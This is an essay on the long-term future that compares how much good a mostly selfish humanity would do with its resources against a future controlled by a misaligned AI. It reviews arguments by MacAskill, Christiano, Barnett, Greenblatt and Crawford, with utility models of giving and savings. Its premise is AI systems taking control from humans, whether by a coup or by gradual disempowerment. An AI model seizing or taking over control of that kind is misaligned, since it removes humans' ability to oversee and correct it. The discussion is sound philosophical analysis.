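# Small altruistic shares and moral trade: how much good a mostly selfish humanity would do with the future, compared with a misaligned AI

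## What is being compared, and the argument in outline

Debates about advanced AI and the far future often compare two outcomes. In one, AI systems do what people ask, and people decide how to use far more resources than Earth has today. In the other, a misaligned AI decides how to use them. An AI is misaligned when its aims differ from those its makers or users intended, and in this debate the term usually means an AI, or a population of AIs, that has taken control from humans.

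If humans keep control of the future, people who own galaxies might spend nearly all of them on themselves. The altruistic share is the fraction of resources that those in control spend on the good of others for its own sake. If that share would be small under human control, it is unclear how much would be lost, morally, if an AI took over.

The resources at stake are very large. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so 1% of them is 200 million. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the people who make the big decisions to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now (*Convergence and Compromise*, 2025).

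Human control and AI control each cover a range of cases. Under human control, billions of people could have a say, or one person could have used AI to seize power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks the second case might plausibly be worse than an AI takeover. AI could gain control through a coup, or humans could lose influence gradually as AI replaces their labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. The argument is easiest to state as a comparison between many humans in control with obedient AI and a misaligned AI in full control.

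### Value as a share of the best attainable future

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. They define the scores in between using gambles. A future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future near-best if it scores above 0.9 and mostly great if it scores above 0.5.

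MacAskill groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction, as a future worth roughly nothing. But he and Moorhouse define extinction as humans dying out with no morally valuable successor, so anyone who gives an AI civilisation a score of 0 has to argue for it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that an asteroid would leave the universe empty of complex life, whereas an AI that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own.

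This report measures a future by the share of possible value it achieves, because a future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still achieve almost none of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little animal suffering and no war. Most people would gladly accept it. But if value is proportional to the resources used, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

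The share also affects how much preventing a takeover matters. Suppose, as MacAskill does for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that the future it then gets is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the remaining risk gains 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible gains 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%. This calculation assumes that a future after an AI takeover is worth nothing; if it had some value, preventing takeover would gain even less. The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. MacAskill once put it below 1%, but raised it to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, many of them about altruism and trade.

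Any such figure depends on the moral view behind it. Total utilitarianism holds that the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a happy life counts the same whether or not a human lives it, and twice as many equally happy lives make a world twice as good. Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, work on aligning AI with human preferences has unclear value and may be roughly neutral, since AIs with alien aims could also be conscious and get what they want.

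A near-best future is much easier to reach on a satiable view, because people need to spend only a modest amount of resources as the view recommends. For someone who holds that common-sense utopia is about as good as things can get, one flourishing solar system might be enough, and what happens in other galaxies matters little unless it is terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible views are like this. For example, a view might cap the value of the whole universe, but if the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the cap. In practice, someone who holds that view would still value twice as many resources twice as much.

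On views that focus on people alive today, a misaligned takeover is bad mainly because it could kill or dispossess everyone, and how distant galaxies are used barely matters. Barnett thinks alignment is clearly valuable on these views, and also for anyone who values the survival of the human species for its own sake. The size of the altruistic share therefore matters most to total utilitarians and to others who want the amount of good to grow roughly in proportion to the resources available.

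### Christiano's two pictures

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two stories people tell about how the future could be good. In the first, people whose lives matter morally want the best for themselves and bargain with each other, which produces a world that is good to live in without anyone needing to aim at the general good. In the second, some people have altruistic values and deliberately use their influence to make the world good.

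Both stories could be true at once, but they attribute the value to different sources, which affects what work to prioritize today. Someone who believes the bargaining story will want efficient markets, effective governments and people who know what makes them happy. The altruist story gives more reason to care about what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them have.

Christiano thought that which story matters more depends on how common altruism will be and how much value altruistic spending creates compared with selfish spending. Judging by his own values, which are close to total utilitarianism, he expected altruists to account for most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. He called his answer on the relative efficiency of the two kinds of spending "mostly vague hand-waving", but he was more confident that altruism would grow. He also guessed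 that a successful bargain among humanity's long-term values would be worse than his own values by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000.

Christiano's post has little about AI with other aims. When a reader asked whether human values would survive long enough to shape the far future, Christiano granted that they could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and said he had not addressed this. He thought people would probably preserve their values through the transition, with between 50% and 90% confidence.

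### Kinds of ends, and how quickly they run out

Selfish ends are things a person wants for their own life, such as survival, comfort, pleasure and status. Idiosyncratic ends are goods that only one person or a small group values, such as a monument to oneself, a private collection of galaxies, or a world run by the customs of one's own culture. Altruistic ends are the good of others, valued for its own sake, so a donation made only for praise does not count.

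Many motives fall between these. Someone who spends a fortune on their friends' happiness cares about others, but only a few, and has no reason to continue once those friends are well provided for. A taste for rich experience is selfish, but a total utilitarian counts the resulting happiness as much as if a benefactor had provided it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a spectrum from things that only one person values to things that everyone values at least a little.

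Altruists also differ in what they want. Some want to help the poor, even if something else would do more good. Others want to do whatever is best, and would change course if they learned what that was. *Convergence and Compromise* is mostly about the second kind, because a very good future may look quite unlike anything people now campaign for.

It also matters how quickly an end runs out of uses for resources. Three patterns come up repeatedly:

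- With linear preferences, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Someone who wants blissful copies of themselves might value 2,000 copies exactly twice as much as 1,000.
- With diminishing returns, each further unit adds less than the one before. If the benefit of money is its square root, $100 brings 10 units of benefit and $400 brings only 20.
- A satiable view has a ceiling that is cheap to approach. If one well-run galaxy already earns a score of 0.95, the other 20 billion can add at most 0.05 between them.

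Diminishing returns alone do not impose a ceiling. The square root of a fortune keeps growing, just more and more slowly.

*Moral public goods* gives an example of a person with both linear and diminishing preferences. The person gets √x units of benefit from spending x dollars on goods such as food, shelter and luxuries, and 0.025 units from every dollar spent on simulations of themselves. Another dollar spent on goods adds about 1/(2√x) units, which is more than 0.025 until x reaches 400. So the first $400 goes on goods and every later dollar goes on simulations. Nearly all of a very large fortune would therefore be spent on the linear preference, which in this example is not altruistic.

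### The argument in five premises

Here is one argument that human control would be much more valuable than control by a misaligned AI, even if most people stay mostly selfish.

1. **Some people keep altruistic aims.** Even with great wealth, AI advisers and the power to alter their own minds, some of those in control still want the good of others for its own sake. What people give today is one source of evidence. Whether their idea of the good would be correct is a harder matter, which comes up under "Diversity of values as protection against moral error".
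2. **Those aims receive more than a trivial share of resources.** "Why wealth might or might not raise the altruistic share" sets out the theory, and "What giving by rich and poor people shows" the data.
3. **Deliberate spending on the good yields far more value per unit than other spending.** The amount of moral value per unit of resources is called value density. "How much value a small altruistic share could produce" compares the value density of altruistic and selfish spending.
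4. **Trade enlarges what altruists obtain.** People who want different things can strike bargains that leave altruists with more than their starting share would buy. "Moral trade between people with different values" and "Goods that many people value a little" cover how this could work, and "Threats, concentrated power and other ways trade can fail" covers how it could go wrong.
5. **A misaligned AI would offer little of this.** It would have few altruistic aims of its own and nobody it needed to bargain with. "Whether a misaligned AI would care about others or have anyone to bargain with" tests the claim directly. The parts on distant agents and on simulations ask whether human values could still gain some influence after an AI had taken over.

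A little algebra shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose that value is linear in resources, that the best use of one unit of resources is worth 1, and that altruists find that use. Let all other spending be worth d per unit on average. A future with altruistic share a is then worth

a + (1 − a)d.

Write a<sub>H</sub> for the altruistic share under humans, including whatever altruists gain by trade, and a<sub>M</sub> for the share under a misaligned AI. If d is the same in both futures, the human one is better by

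(a<sub>H</sub> − a<sub>M</sub>)(1 − d).

If the altruistic share is 5% under humans and zero under the AI, and d is 0.01, the gap is just under 0.05. Almost all of it comes from the altruists, because selfish spending has the same value density in both cases and largely cancels out.

The gap closes if a misaligned AI would be as altruistic as humans, or if ordinary selfish spending is nearly as valuable as deliberate spending on the good. Barnett raises the first possibility, arguing that an AI that learned from human writing may absorb human moral concepts, and that few humans are total utilitarians anyway. He also expects conscious experience to arise as a by-product of consumption in either future, which supports giving d the same value in both. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, challenges the assumption that altruists find the best use of what they have.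 Even if people with good values have an outsized influence on the future, it may be unclear whether they would make it go well.

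## How much value a small altruistic share could produce

According to the third premise, spending that aims at the good produces far more value per unit of resources than spending with any other purpose. Suppose two people each spend a star's energy on computers. One runs billions of happy minds, and the other runs a display that makes the star flash in the colours of a sports team. On most moral views that give weight to wellbeing, the first person produces nearly all the value.

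### Two value densities

The formula in the outline assumed that altruists find the best use of what they have. Without that assumption, their spending needs a value density of its own. Let a now stand for that density, s for the altruistic share, and b for the average value density of all other spending. The future as a whole then scores

V = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

With an altruistic share of 10% and altruists who spend perfectly (s = 0.1 and a = 1), the total depends on b as follows:

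| Value density of other spending (b) | Value from altruists | Value from everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | about 0.101 |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.045 | 0.055 |
| about −0.11 | 0.1 | about −0.1 | 0 |

If other spending is close to worthless, the altruists' tenth of spending produces almost all the value. But if other spending does harm, it can cancel everything the altruists achieve even when each unit does only a ninth as much harm as a unit of altruistic spending does good, because there is nine times as much of it.

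Altruists account for more than half of a positive total whenever a is more than (1 − s)/s times b. If they have a 10% share, their spending has to produce more than nine times as much value per unit of resources as other spending. Christiano guesses in *Why might the future be good?* that altruists with 1% of resources would still create most of the value. For that to be true, the ratio would have to be more than 99. He thinks altruistic aims create "many times more value" than self-interest, but gives no figure.

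### Why deliberate spending might do so much more

Christiano first argues that, by altruists' own standards, their spending should do at least as much good as anyone else's, because they could switch to pursuing self-interest if that did more good. This means a is at least as large as b, but not necessarily much larger.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect a small altruistic share to add a lot of value. First, self-interest may lead people to build a world that is good for themselves, but it is unlikely to make them create as many new people as they could, and he thinks large populations are a huge source of value. Second, self-interest does little to ensure that new generations lead happy lives, since he sees no law of nature that makes productive people happy. The future might consist mostly of automation that experiences nothing, or of minds that crave survival and feel no joy, and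 neither population would have a selfish reason to make itself happier.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar case in terms of computation when he debated Barnett in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He expects only a tiny fraction of future computation to go towards running the economy, and only part of that to involve anything that matters morally. An AI that schedules freight might have experiences, but nobody designed it to have good ones, whereas someone who wants to create the best possible lives can choose every detail of the minds they run. Greenblatt thinks people will mostly get specific things by trying to make them, because optimisation is so powerful. He thinks this pattern is already visible among the very rich, whose yachts do little good or harm compared with what the same money could do if they gave it away well.

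Some valuable things are also useful, so people will produce them even if they don't care about value. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill at Forethought, mentions knowledge, complex life and feats of engineering, each of which might be good in itself and helps with almost any project. Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect a large shortfall in value, because a civilisation that wants knowledge only as a tool will stop seeking it once learning more isn't worth the effort. Similarly, someone who buys books only to be well read will end up with far fewer than someone who loves owning them.

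None of this gives a number for a/b. For a related comparison, Greenblatt suggests that if two agents both try to create the best experiences but disagree about what those are, each might easily rate the other's work as 100 times less valuable per unit of computation. This makes it plausible that untargeted spending scores very low, but altruistic spending may score low too. Most altruists will be slightly wrong by any given standard, and if small disagreements about the good reduce value that much, their value density may be nearer 0.01 than 1. A 10% share would then produce 0.001, about the same as the other 90% produces when b is 0.001. Greenblatt avoids this result by expecting people who reflect carefully on morality to end up largely agreeing. Someone who doubts that should also doubt that a small altruistic share would produce much.

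### Harm as a side effect

Greenblatt thinks people would spend perhaps 10–20% of resources well if humans kept control. He bases this guess partly on how much billionaires give today, and he considers this share the main reason to prefer human control.

Barnett replied that selfish values can do harm, so a mix of 90% selfish and 10% altruistic values does not produce a future that is 90% worthless and 10% utopia. He gives the example of factory farming, where demand for cheap meat has created an enormous industry that makes animals suffer, while society spends a small amount on reducing that suffering. Barnett finds it unclear whether this spending makes up for the harm.

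The damage is not small today. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) writes that Americans kill about ten billion farmed land animals a year, roughly 30 for each person, and thinks these animals probably have lives not worth living. Technology made their lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors some of the time so that they got enough vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep the birds indoors permanently, and antibiotics let farmers pack them closer together.

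Greenblatt accepts that selfish spending could do this kind of harm but doubts that it will matter much in the long run. People who buy meat do not want the animal to suffer. The suffering is a side effect, and he expects that as technology advances, side effects will matter less compared with what people intend. He thinks the cheapest possible way to make meat would very likely involve no animal suffering.

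West had set out a fuller version of this argument, which he credits to an anonymous friend. It starts by claiming that people are "generally not evil, just lazy", so they cause suffering only when that saves them effort. The most efficient methods do not seem to require suffering. Cars and trucks replaced horses and mules, and robots that feel nothing could harvest cocoa more cheaply than enslaved workers. As technology improves, convenience alone should move people towards methods that cause less suffering. West adds that some people already pay a little more for products they believe are less cruel, while no large group pays extra for cruelty.

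Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, accepts the point about paying a little more but rejects the one about efficiency. Trucks replaced mules because mules are physically weaker. They would have replaced mules that felt nothing too, so this is no evidence that suffering itself is inefficient. A digital mind could be free of a mule's physical limits and still suffer. Some work might even require suffering, such as experiments that study the subject's feelings.

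West replied that quicksort, a highly efficient method for sorting a list, presumably feels nothing, and that he would expect a sorting program that suffered to be slower. He did not know whether this carries over to more complex programs, and he had become more worried since 2017 that suffering might be useful. But he thought a few examples of useful suffering would not make the future bad overall, because that would require most computation to involve suffering.

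Whether West is right depends on how intense the suffering is. With s at 0.1 and a at 1, every other unit of resources could have a value of −0.1 and the total would still be slightly positive. But if suffering can be as intense as the best happiness, the total falls to zero when a ninth of the selfish spending has a value of −1. Suffering that is only a side effect is unlikely to be that intense, because nobody is trying to produce it. This supports Greenblatt, at least for people who weigh suffering and happiness equally.

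A commenter on West's post described a source of suffering that better technology might not prevent. For someone who wants to play a character in a realistic historical world, the easiest way might be to simulate that world with conscious inhabitants. The inhabitants' experiences would be part of the entertainment, so more efficient production would not remove them. The universe has room for so much computation that even a rare hobby of this kind could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

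Another comment, from the writer Brian Tomasik, helps explain why b might end up close to zero instead of well above it. If efficient methods remove suffering by removing consciousness, they also remove happiness. For example, growing meat without an animal prevents a miserable life without creating a good one.

In the comparison with a misaligned AI, such harm largely cancels out if it is similar in both futures. Greenblatt expects it to be, because most serious economic activity would be similar. If b is −0.05 in both futures, and the altruistic share is 10% under humans and zero under the AI, the human future is ahead by 0.105, compared with 0.1 if other spending were neutral. Barnett's objection therefore challenges the claim that a human future would be good more than the claim that it would be better than the AI's. It weakens the second claim only if humans would cause harm that an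 AI would not. Meat production might be an example, since an AI would not eat meat.

### What selfish spending is worth in itself

Selfish consumption also produces some value. Barnett pointed out that consumption includes people making themselves happy, and he saw no reason for a utilitarian to discount happiness because its motive was selfish. For a while Greenblatt took him to be claiming that most value would come from the experiences of AI workers as they produced goods, but Barnett said his argument did not depend on that.

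Greenblatt answered that selfish people have no reason to create more people unless they want the company, so the ten billion or so humans who might control the future would be "radically inefficient at producing moral value". If they shared 20 billion galaxies equally, each would have two. One person, however well they lived, probably couldn't turn two galaxies into a proportionate amount of happiness, while an altruist could fill the same galaxies with people.

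Barnett thought a utilitarian might prefer unaligned AIs to human control if aligned AI would enrich a small number of humans, while unaligned AIs would form a far larger population, each with less wealth. Greenblatt was not convinced that there would be more AIs. He also thought both populations would be negligible next to the computation that someone would devote to creating value on purpose.

This leaves open how much happiness a selfish person would choose to buy. Greenblatt's point about numbers holds for people who want one good life each, but people can selfishly want much more. Moorhouse and MacAskill list thousands of blissful copies of oneself, galaxies kept as collector's items, and shrines among the wants that could absorb a vast fortune. A total utilitarian who counts each copy separately would value the copies almost as highly as an altruist's project, and would see almost no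 value in the galaxies or shrines. If a ninth of all selfish spending went on blissful copies, and they were as good as anything an altruist could create, that spending would produce as much value as a 10% altruistic share. So the average value of selfish spending could depend on which of these tastes are common among people who already have everything else.

Selfish people can also create others because they want company. In *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, lc, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, imagines a future in which a dozen or more people hold most of the power. They create new people to be their friends, romantic partners and subordinates, and build worlds where they can enjoy saving others. Most of the beings who matter morally would then be these companions, and their lives would depend on what kind of company the powerful enjoy. Someone who wants cheerful friends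 might create many good lives without any altruistic aim, but lc thinks someone who enjoys domination could make the outcome worse than a universe full of paperclips.

One commenter thought that people who created conscious slaves would probably come to regret it, especially with AI to help them think. Another replied that a significant portion of people capable of creating suffering beings would find the suffering amusing. Neither offered evidence about how common such people are. The number of companions people would create is also uncertain. A person has time for only so many friends, so friendship alone may use only a tiny part of a galaxy. A desire for admirers has no such limit, and someone with that desire may care much more about how the admirers behave than how they feel.

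Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether self-interest could be enough to reach a mostly great future. They start with an analogy that suggests it could. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, but people made it rich by pursuing their own wealth, because cooperation and trade made both sides richer. Perhaps people who get better at securing what is good for themselves could likewise produce nearly all the good that is possible.

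They think this could work if two philosophical claims were true. The first is the total utilitarian account of value. The second is what they call meta-ethical hedonism, on which goodness is a property of experiences that people notice directly, so having a good experience makes a person more likely to believe it is good. Selfish people who explored what minds can feel would then tend to discover the same excellent experiences and seek them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both claims but are not confident in either.

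Even if both are true, self-interest could fail to produce the best outcomes. The best experiences might be available only to minds very unlike ours. A human, for example, cannot know what it is like to be a bat without ceasing to be human. A selfish person has little reason to spend resources on creating experiences that only someone else can have. People may also reject what is best for them. Even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, many would refuse to become machines for producing it, perhaps reasonably.

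Without those two claims, the link between self-interest and the overall good is even weaker. People could perfect their own lives without creating more good lives, or create digital servants with poor lives because they were useful. If nature or beauty has value apart from its benefit to anyone, selfish people have no reason to protect that value. The analogy with wealth misses these problems because wealth always belongs to someone who wants it. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a world run on self-interest could be vastly better than today's and still achieve only a fraction of the good that was possible.

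### Whether people with good values would have the most influence

All of this takes the altruistic share as given. Christiano expects it to grow because patient people gain influence over time. They save more, may have more children in order to shape the future, and use political power for distant ends. Neil Crawford disputes this in *Should we expect the future to be good* (2024), which he wrote during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing futures with vast amounts of suffering. He breaks Christiano's case into three premises:

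1. People who care most about the long-term future will have an outsized influence on it.
2. Their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's by his own standards.
3. If people with such values have that influence, the future will be good.

Crawford rejects the second premise because fanatics care about the future too. Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have all had visions of how the world should be and have tried hard to bring them about. To see what this could mean, he uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to model how the shares of different groups in a population change:

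dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = x<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − f̄)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the share of the population in group i, f<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows when its values spread faster than average.

He first considers a population without fanatics. If people with good values begin as 1% of the population and their values spread 50% faster than those of people who care only about the short term, they make up about 10% after five years and 60% after ten. He then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread 20% faster than the people with good values. The share of people with good values now peaks at just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

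Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he admits it is implausible that any one fanatical group would keep a lead indefinitely. He finds it just as implausible that people with good values would always spread their ideas faster than every fanatical group. Impartial concern for others may appeal widely in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear, when simple stories and strong group identities attract people.

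A group's influence depends on more than its size. People with good values may reason better and cooperate more, which helps them achieve their aims. Fanatics are more willing to seize power by force and silence anyone who disagrees, so even a small group of them can be dangerous. Crawford thinks people with good values may be ahead in using technology for now, but that fanatics could catch up and would be less hesitant to use it in drastic ways.

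Caution also weakens the first premise. Someone who cares about the distant future and knows how uncertain it is has strong reasons to avoid drastic, irreversible steps, while people with short-term goals may take them without thinking about the consequences. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have had effects far beyond its aims.

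The damage fanatics would do depends on what they want. If they spent their share on monuments and rituals, its value density might be close to zero, and the main loss would be whatever they took from altruists. But if a fanatical regime set out to punish its enemies forever, its spending would do as much harm as altruistic spending does good, because both would be deliberately optimised for their goals. A 10% share spent this way, at a value density of −1, would cancel a 10% share that altruists spent perfectly.

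The third premise can fail even if people with good values are in full control. They might build an AI that does not share their values, or one that shares them and permanently enforces some they would have rejected after more thought. They might also come into conflict with aliens. Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good.

Well-meant spending can also do harm without an accident of this kind. One commenter on West's post worried that people might spread wild animals to other planets out of love for nature, creating avoidable suffering. Barnett notes that spending on environmental conservation could count as altruism, but he does not consider it very moral because wild animals suffer so much. If half of a 10% altruistic share went to projects with a value density of −0.2 and half to the best projects available, altruists would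 add 0.04 to the value of the future instead of 0.1.

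## Why wealth might or might not raise the altruistic share

The 10% altruistic share used so far was only an assumption. The main theoretical reason to expect a share that large, or much larger, is that future people may be extremely rich, and rich people run short of things to buy for themselves. It is much harder to run out of people to help or happy lives to create.

Forethought argues that most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences, and that the selfish ones usually meet diminishing returns sooner. Past some level of wealth, an extra dollar therefore does more for a person's altruistic aims than for their selfish ones. Someone with even a weak wish to do good would spend almost all their money on it if they were rich enough.

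### The condition for a rising share

Suppose a person divides their wealth between x, spending on themselves, and g, spending on others, so as to maximise

U = x<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1−γ) + k·g<sup>1−η</sup>/(1−η).

Here k is the weight the person gives to others, and γ (gamma) and η (eta) set how quickly returns diminish. One more unit of selfish spending adds x<sup>−γ</sup>. If γ is 1, doubling x halves the value of the next unit, and if γ is 2, doubling x cuts it to a quarter. If γ is 0, returns never diminish. The exponent η works the same way for spending on others. (When an exponent is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces that term.)

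The person does best when the last unit spent on each side adds the same amount, because otherwise they could gain by moving money from one side to the other. So x<sup>−γ</sup> = k·g<sup>−η</sup>, which gives

g = k<sup>1/η</sup>·x<sup>γ/η</sup>, and therefore g/x = k<sup>1/η</sup>·x<sup>γ/η − 1</sup>.

People spend more on themselves as they get richer, so the altruistic share rises with wealth only if γ is greater than η, meaning that selfish spending loses value faster than altruistic spending does.

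If γ = 2 and η = 1, a person who gives away 2 out of a wealth of 100 has a k of about 0.0002. With wealth of 10,000, the same person would give about 51%, and with 1,000,000, about 93%. Their generosity, as measured by k, is the same throughout, and at 1,000,000 they spend nearly 700 times as much on themselves as they did at 100. With a lower k, the shift happens at higher levels of wealth, but someone who gives 0.2% at a wealth of 100 would still give 80% at 1,000,000.

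Other exponents lead to very different results. Each row below describes a person who gives 2% when their wealth is 100:

| γ (selfish spending) | η (altruistic spending) | Share given at wealth of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 1 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |

The top row uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's formal version of the argument, in which utility is f(x) + y. The selfish part, f(x), has diminishing returns, and the altruistic part, y, does not. Economists call these preferences quasilinear. The person in this row spends 98 on themselves however rich they become and gives everything above that to others.

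How quickly giving rises relative to selfish spending depends heavily on the size of the gap between γ and η. With γ at 1.1 and η at 1, the ratio of giving to selfish spending grows only as the tenth root of selfish spending, so selfish spending has to rise ten-billion-fold for the ratio to rise tenfold. Even if this person became a billion times richer, they would give only about 14%.

It is also far from obvious that η is low. A donor who wants nobody to be poor has little left to buy once poverty ends, so their η becomes high. A donor who wants as many happy lives as possible can keep spending on them as long as resources last, so their η stays close to 0. The satiation argument therefore works best for total utilitarians and people with similar views, and much less well for the kinds of altruism common today. The exponents could also change as wealth grows a millionfold.

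In the row where both exponents are 1, wealth makes no difference. These are Cobb–Douglas preferences, which economists often write as

U = (1 − α)·ln x + α·ln g.

A person with these preferences gives the fraction α however wealthy they are, just as a religious believer might give a tenth of their income whether it is small or vast. The share stays constant because the person's selfish and altruistic wants run into diminishing returns at the same rate.

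### Selfish wants that never run out

In the earlier example of ordinary goods and simulations of oneself, a linear selfish preference absorbed nearly all of a very large fortune. A wish for ever more years of bliss could do the same. To see what this does to giving, let z be spending on copies of oneself, and add a term m·z to the person's utility, so that each unit spent on copies always adds m. The person now gives to others only until the last gift adds no more than a copy would, which happens at

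g = (k/m)<sup>1/η</sup>.

That sum stays fixed as wealth grows. If it is 10,000, the altruistic share is 1% of a fortune of a million and 0.001% of a fortune of a billion.

If altruistic preferences are linear too, a person will spend everything left over after ordinary comforts on whichever preference has the larger weight. Someone with a weight of 0.49 on others and 0.51 on copies would give nothing. Slightly more weight on others would lead them to give it all, so among people this rich, a small difference in character could decide how a galaxy is used.

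Forethought accepts that most resources would go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, but those preferences need not be altruistic. They could be selfish, or they could come from an ideology whose followers want ever more of something that benefits nobody. Some preferences might even be convex, meaning that each further unit is worth more than the last, as it might be for a collector close to completing a set. Forethought thinks that the altruistic share will probably rise, but that the argument gives no strong reason to expect most resources to be spent altruistically.

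Status rivalry is a harder case. People value positional goods because they have more of them than others do. Forethought's example is wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. How altruistic people remain under this kind of rivalry depends on what they compete over.

Suppose first that people care about ratios, such as having twice as much as the next person. If everyone becomes ten times richer and spends ten times as much on the contest, nobody's position changes, and an extra unit of spending improves it by only a tenth as much as before. The value of that unit falls by the same factor that wealth rises, as if γ were 1, no matter how quickly each person's satisfaction from being further ahead would diminish. The altruistic share then rises only if η is below 1.

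If rivals instead count the absolute gap, such as having five more installations than the other side, each extra installation widens the gap by one, however wealthy they are. The contest then works like a linear preference and can absorb almost all their wealth.

All of this describes one person deciding alone. Forethought argues that if enough people care even slightly about the same goal and can coordinate, they may shift all their spending towards it. The section "Goods that many people value a little" covers this possibility.

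### Dai and Barnett on whether selfish wants run out

In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett (2023) predicts that people will use aligned AIs mostly to raise their own consumption. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked what selfish consumption would look like in a million years, after technology had matured. He expected selfish desires to be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, so most spending would go to moral values, which can use resources on any scale. He added that this might be a failure of his imagination.

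Dai also thought economic competition does little to settle the matter. It favours agents who want resources and are good at getting them. Once the rush to claim resources is over, those agents may still have considerable freedom in how they use them.

Barnett replied that most people today are essentially selfish and that it is very unclear whether selfish preferences can be satisfied at all. Although people are far richer than their ancestors, he did not find it obvious that they are more altruistic, at least judging by the fraction of income they give to charity. He called the debate complicated and did not claim to have settled it. The data on giving are in the section "What giving by rich and poor people shows".

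The historical comparison is weaker evidence against Dai's prediction than it first appears. As people became richer, they also got new things to buy, such as cars, air travel and modern medicine. Even people who tire quickly of any one product may keep spending on themselves as long as new products appear. Dai's prediction is about a time when there is little left to invent, and so few new products to buy.

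Barnett's evidence applies more directly to the decades after advanced AI arrives, when the range of products would probably be growing faster than ever. People may decide what happens to distant galaxies during those decades. Mature technology would not necessarily help Dai's case either, because it would make it possible to satisfy some linear wants for the first time. For example, people can't buy copies of themselves today, so we don't know how many would want a million copies.

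### Whether patient altruists come to own more

The altruistic share could also rise without anyone becoming more generous, if altruists came to own a larger part of the world's wealth. Christiano expects patient people to gain influence partly through such a shift in wealth, because savings compound.

Suppose altruists start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest 90% of their returns, while everyone else reinvests 50%. If wealth earns 10% a year, the altruists' wealth grows by 9% a year and other people's by 5%, and altruists own half of all wealth after about 120 years. If wealth earns 100% a year, this takes about 20 years.

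Patient families have not come to own most of the world's wealth so far. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why, and why this could change. Today capital needs workers, and someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. So when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which limits how far ahead they can get. Once robots can replace workers in everything, more capital stays useful and nearly all income goes to its owners, so the wealth gap keeps growing between people who persistently save more and everyone else.

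Fortunes have also tended to end when an heir squandered them or a foundation spent them. Trammell and Patel expect owners to find better ways to restrict their successors, such as trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly. They also expect a growing share of income to go to charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

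AI could also make it easier to pass on values along with money. Christiano notes that children inherit their parents' values poorly, and that a foundation's aims drift towards those of the staff it hires. An AI successor might keep the original owner's aims exactly.

The obvious objection is that patience can serve any goal. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Trammell said that whoever does not tire of capital will save more and, in the long run, own most of the wealth. He mentioned several kinds of people who might qualify:

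- people who want to explore the universe or turn their own head into a "galaxy brain"
- people who want to fill the universe with monuments to themselves
- people competing over what society believes
- total utilitarians who want to create happy beings

Saving equally rewards everyone who always wants more wealth, whether or not they are altruists. This group would also include Crawford's patient fanatics, from the previous section. The altruistic share would therefore end up close to the altruists' share of the group's wealth, and nobody knows how large that is.

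Christiano thought that narrowly selfish preferences would lose influence over time, because people who care only about themselves have little reason to plan for the next thousand years. That is true of people with ordinary lifespans, but someone who expects to live for a million years has a selfish reason to save for that future. Much longer lives would therefore remove much of the advantage that altruists get from patience.

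The economist Alex Imas, the other guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, doubted that many people want wealth without limit. He thinks people usually accumulate wealth partly to be admired, and then spend it, as industrialists did when they built libraries. He added that if people stop wanting more capital, returns fall and there is less reason to save. But Imas had no answer to the suggestion that a few people who do want unlimited wealth would be enough if wealth were sufficiently concentrated. Trammell thought such people already exist, and that the only reason they have not taken over is that their fortunes were broken up.

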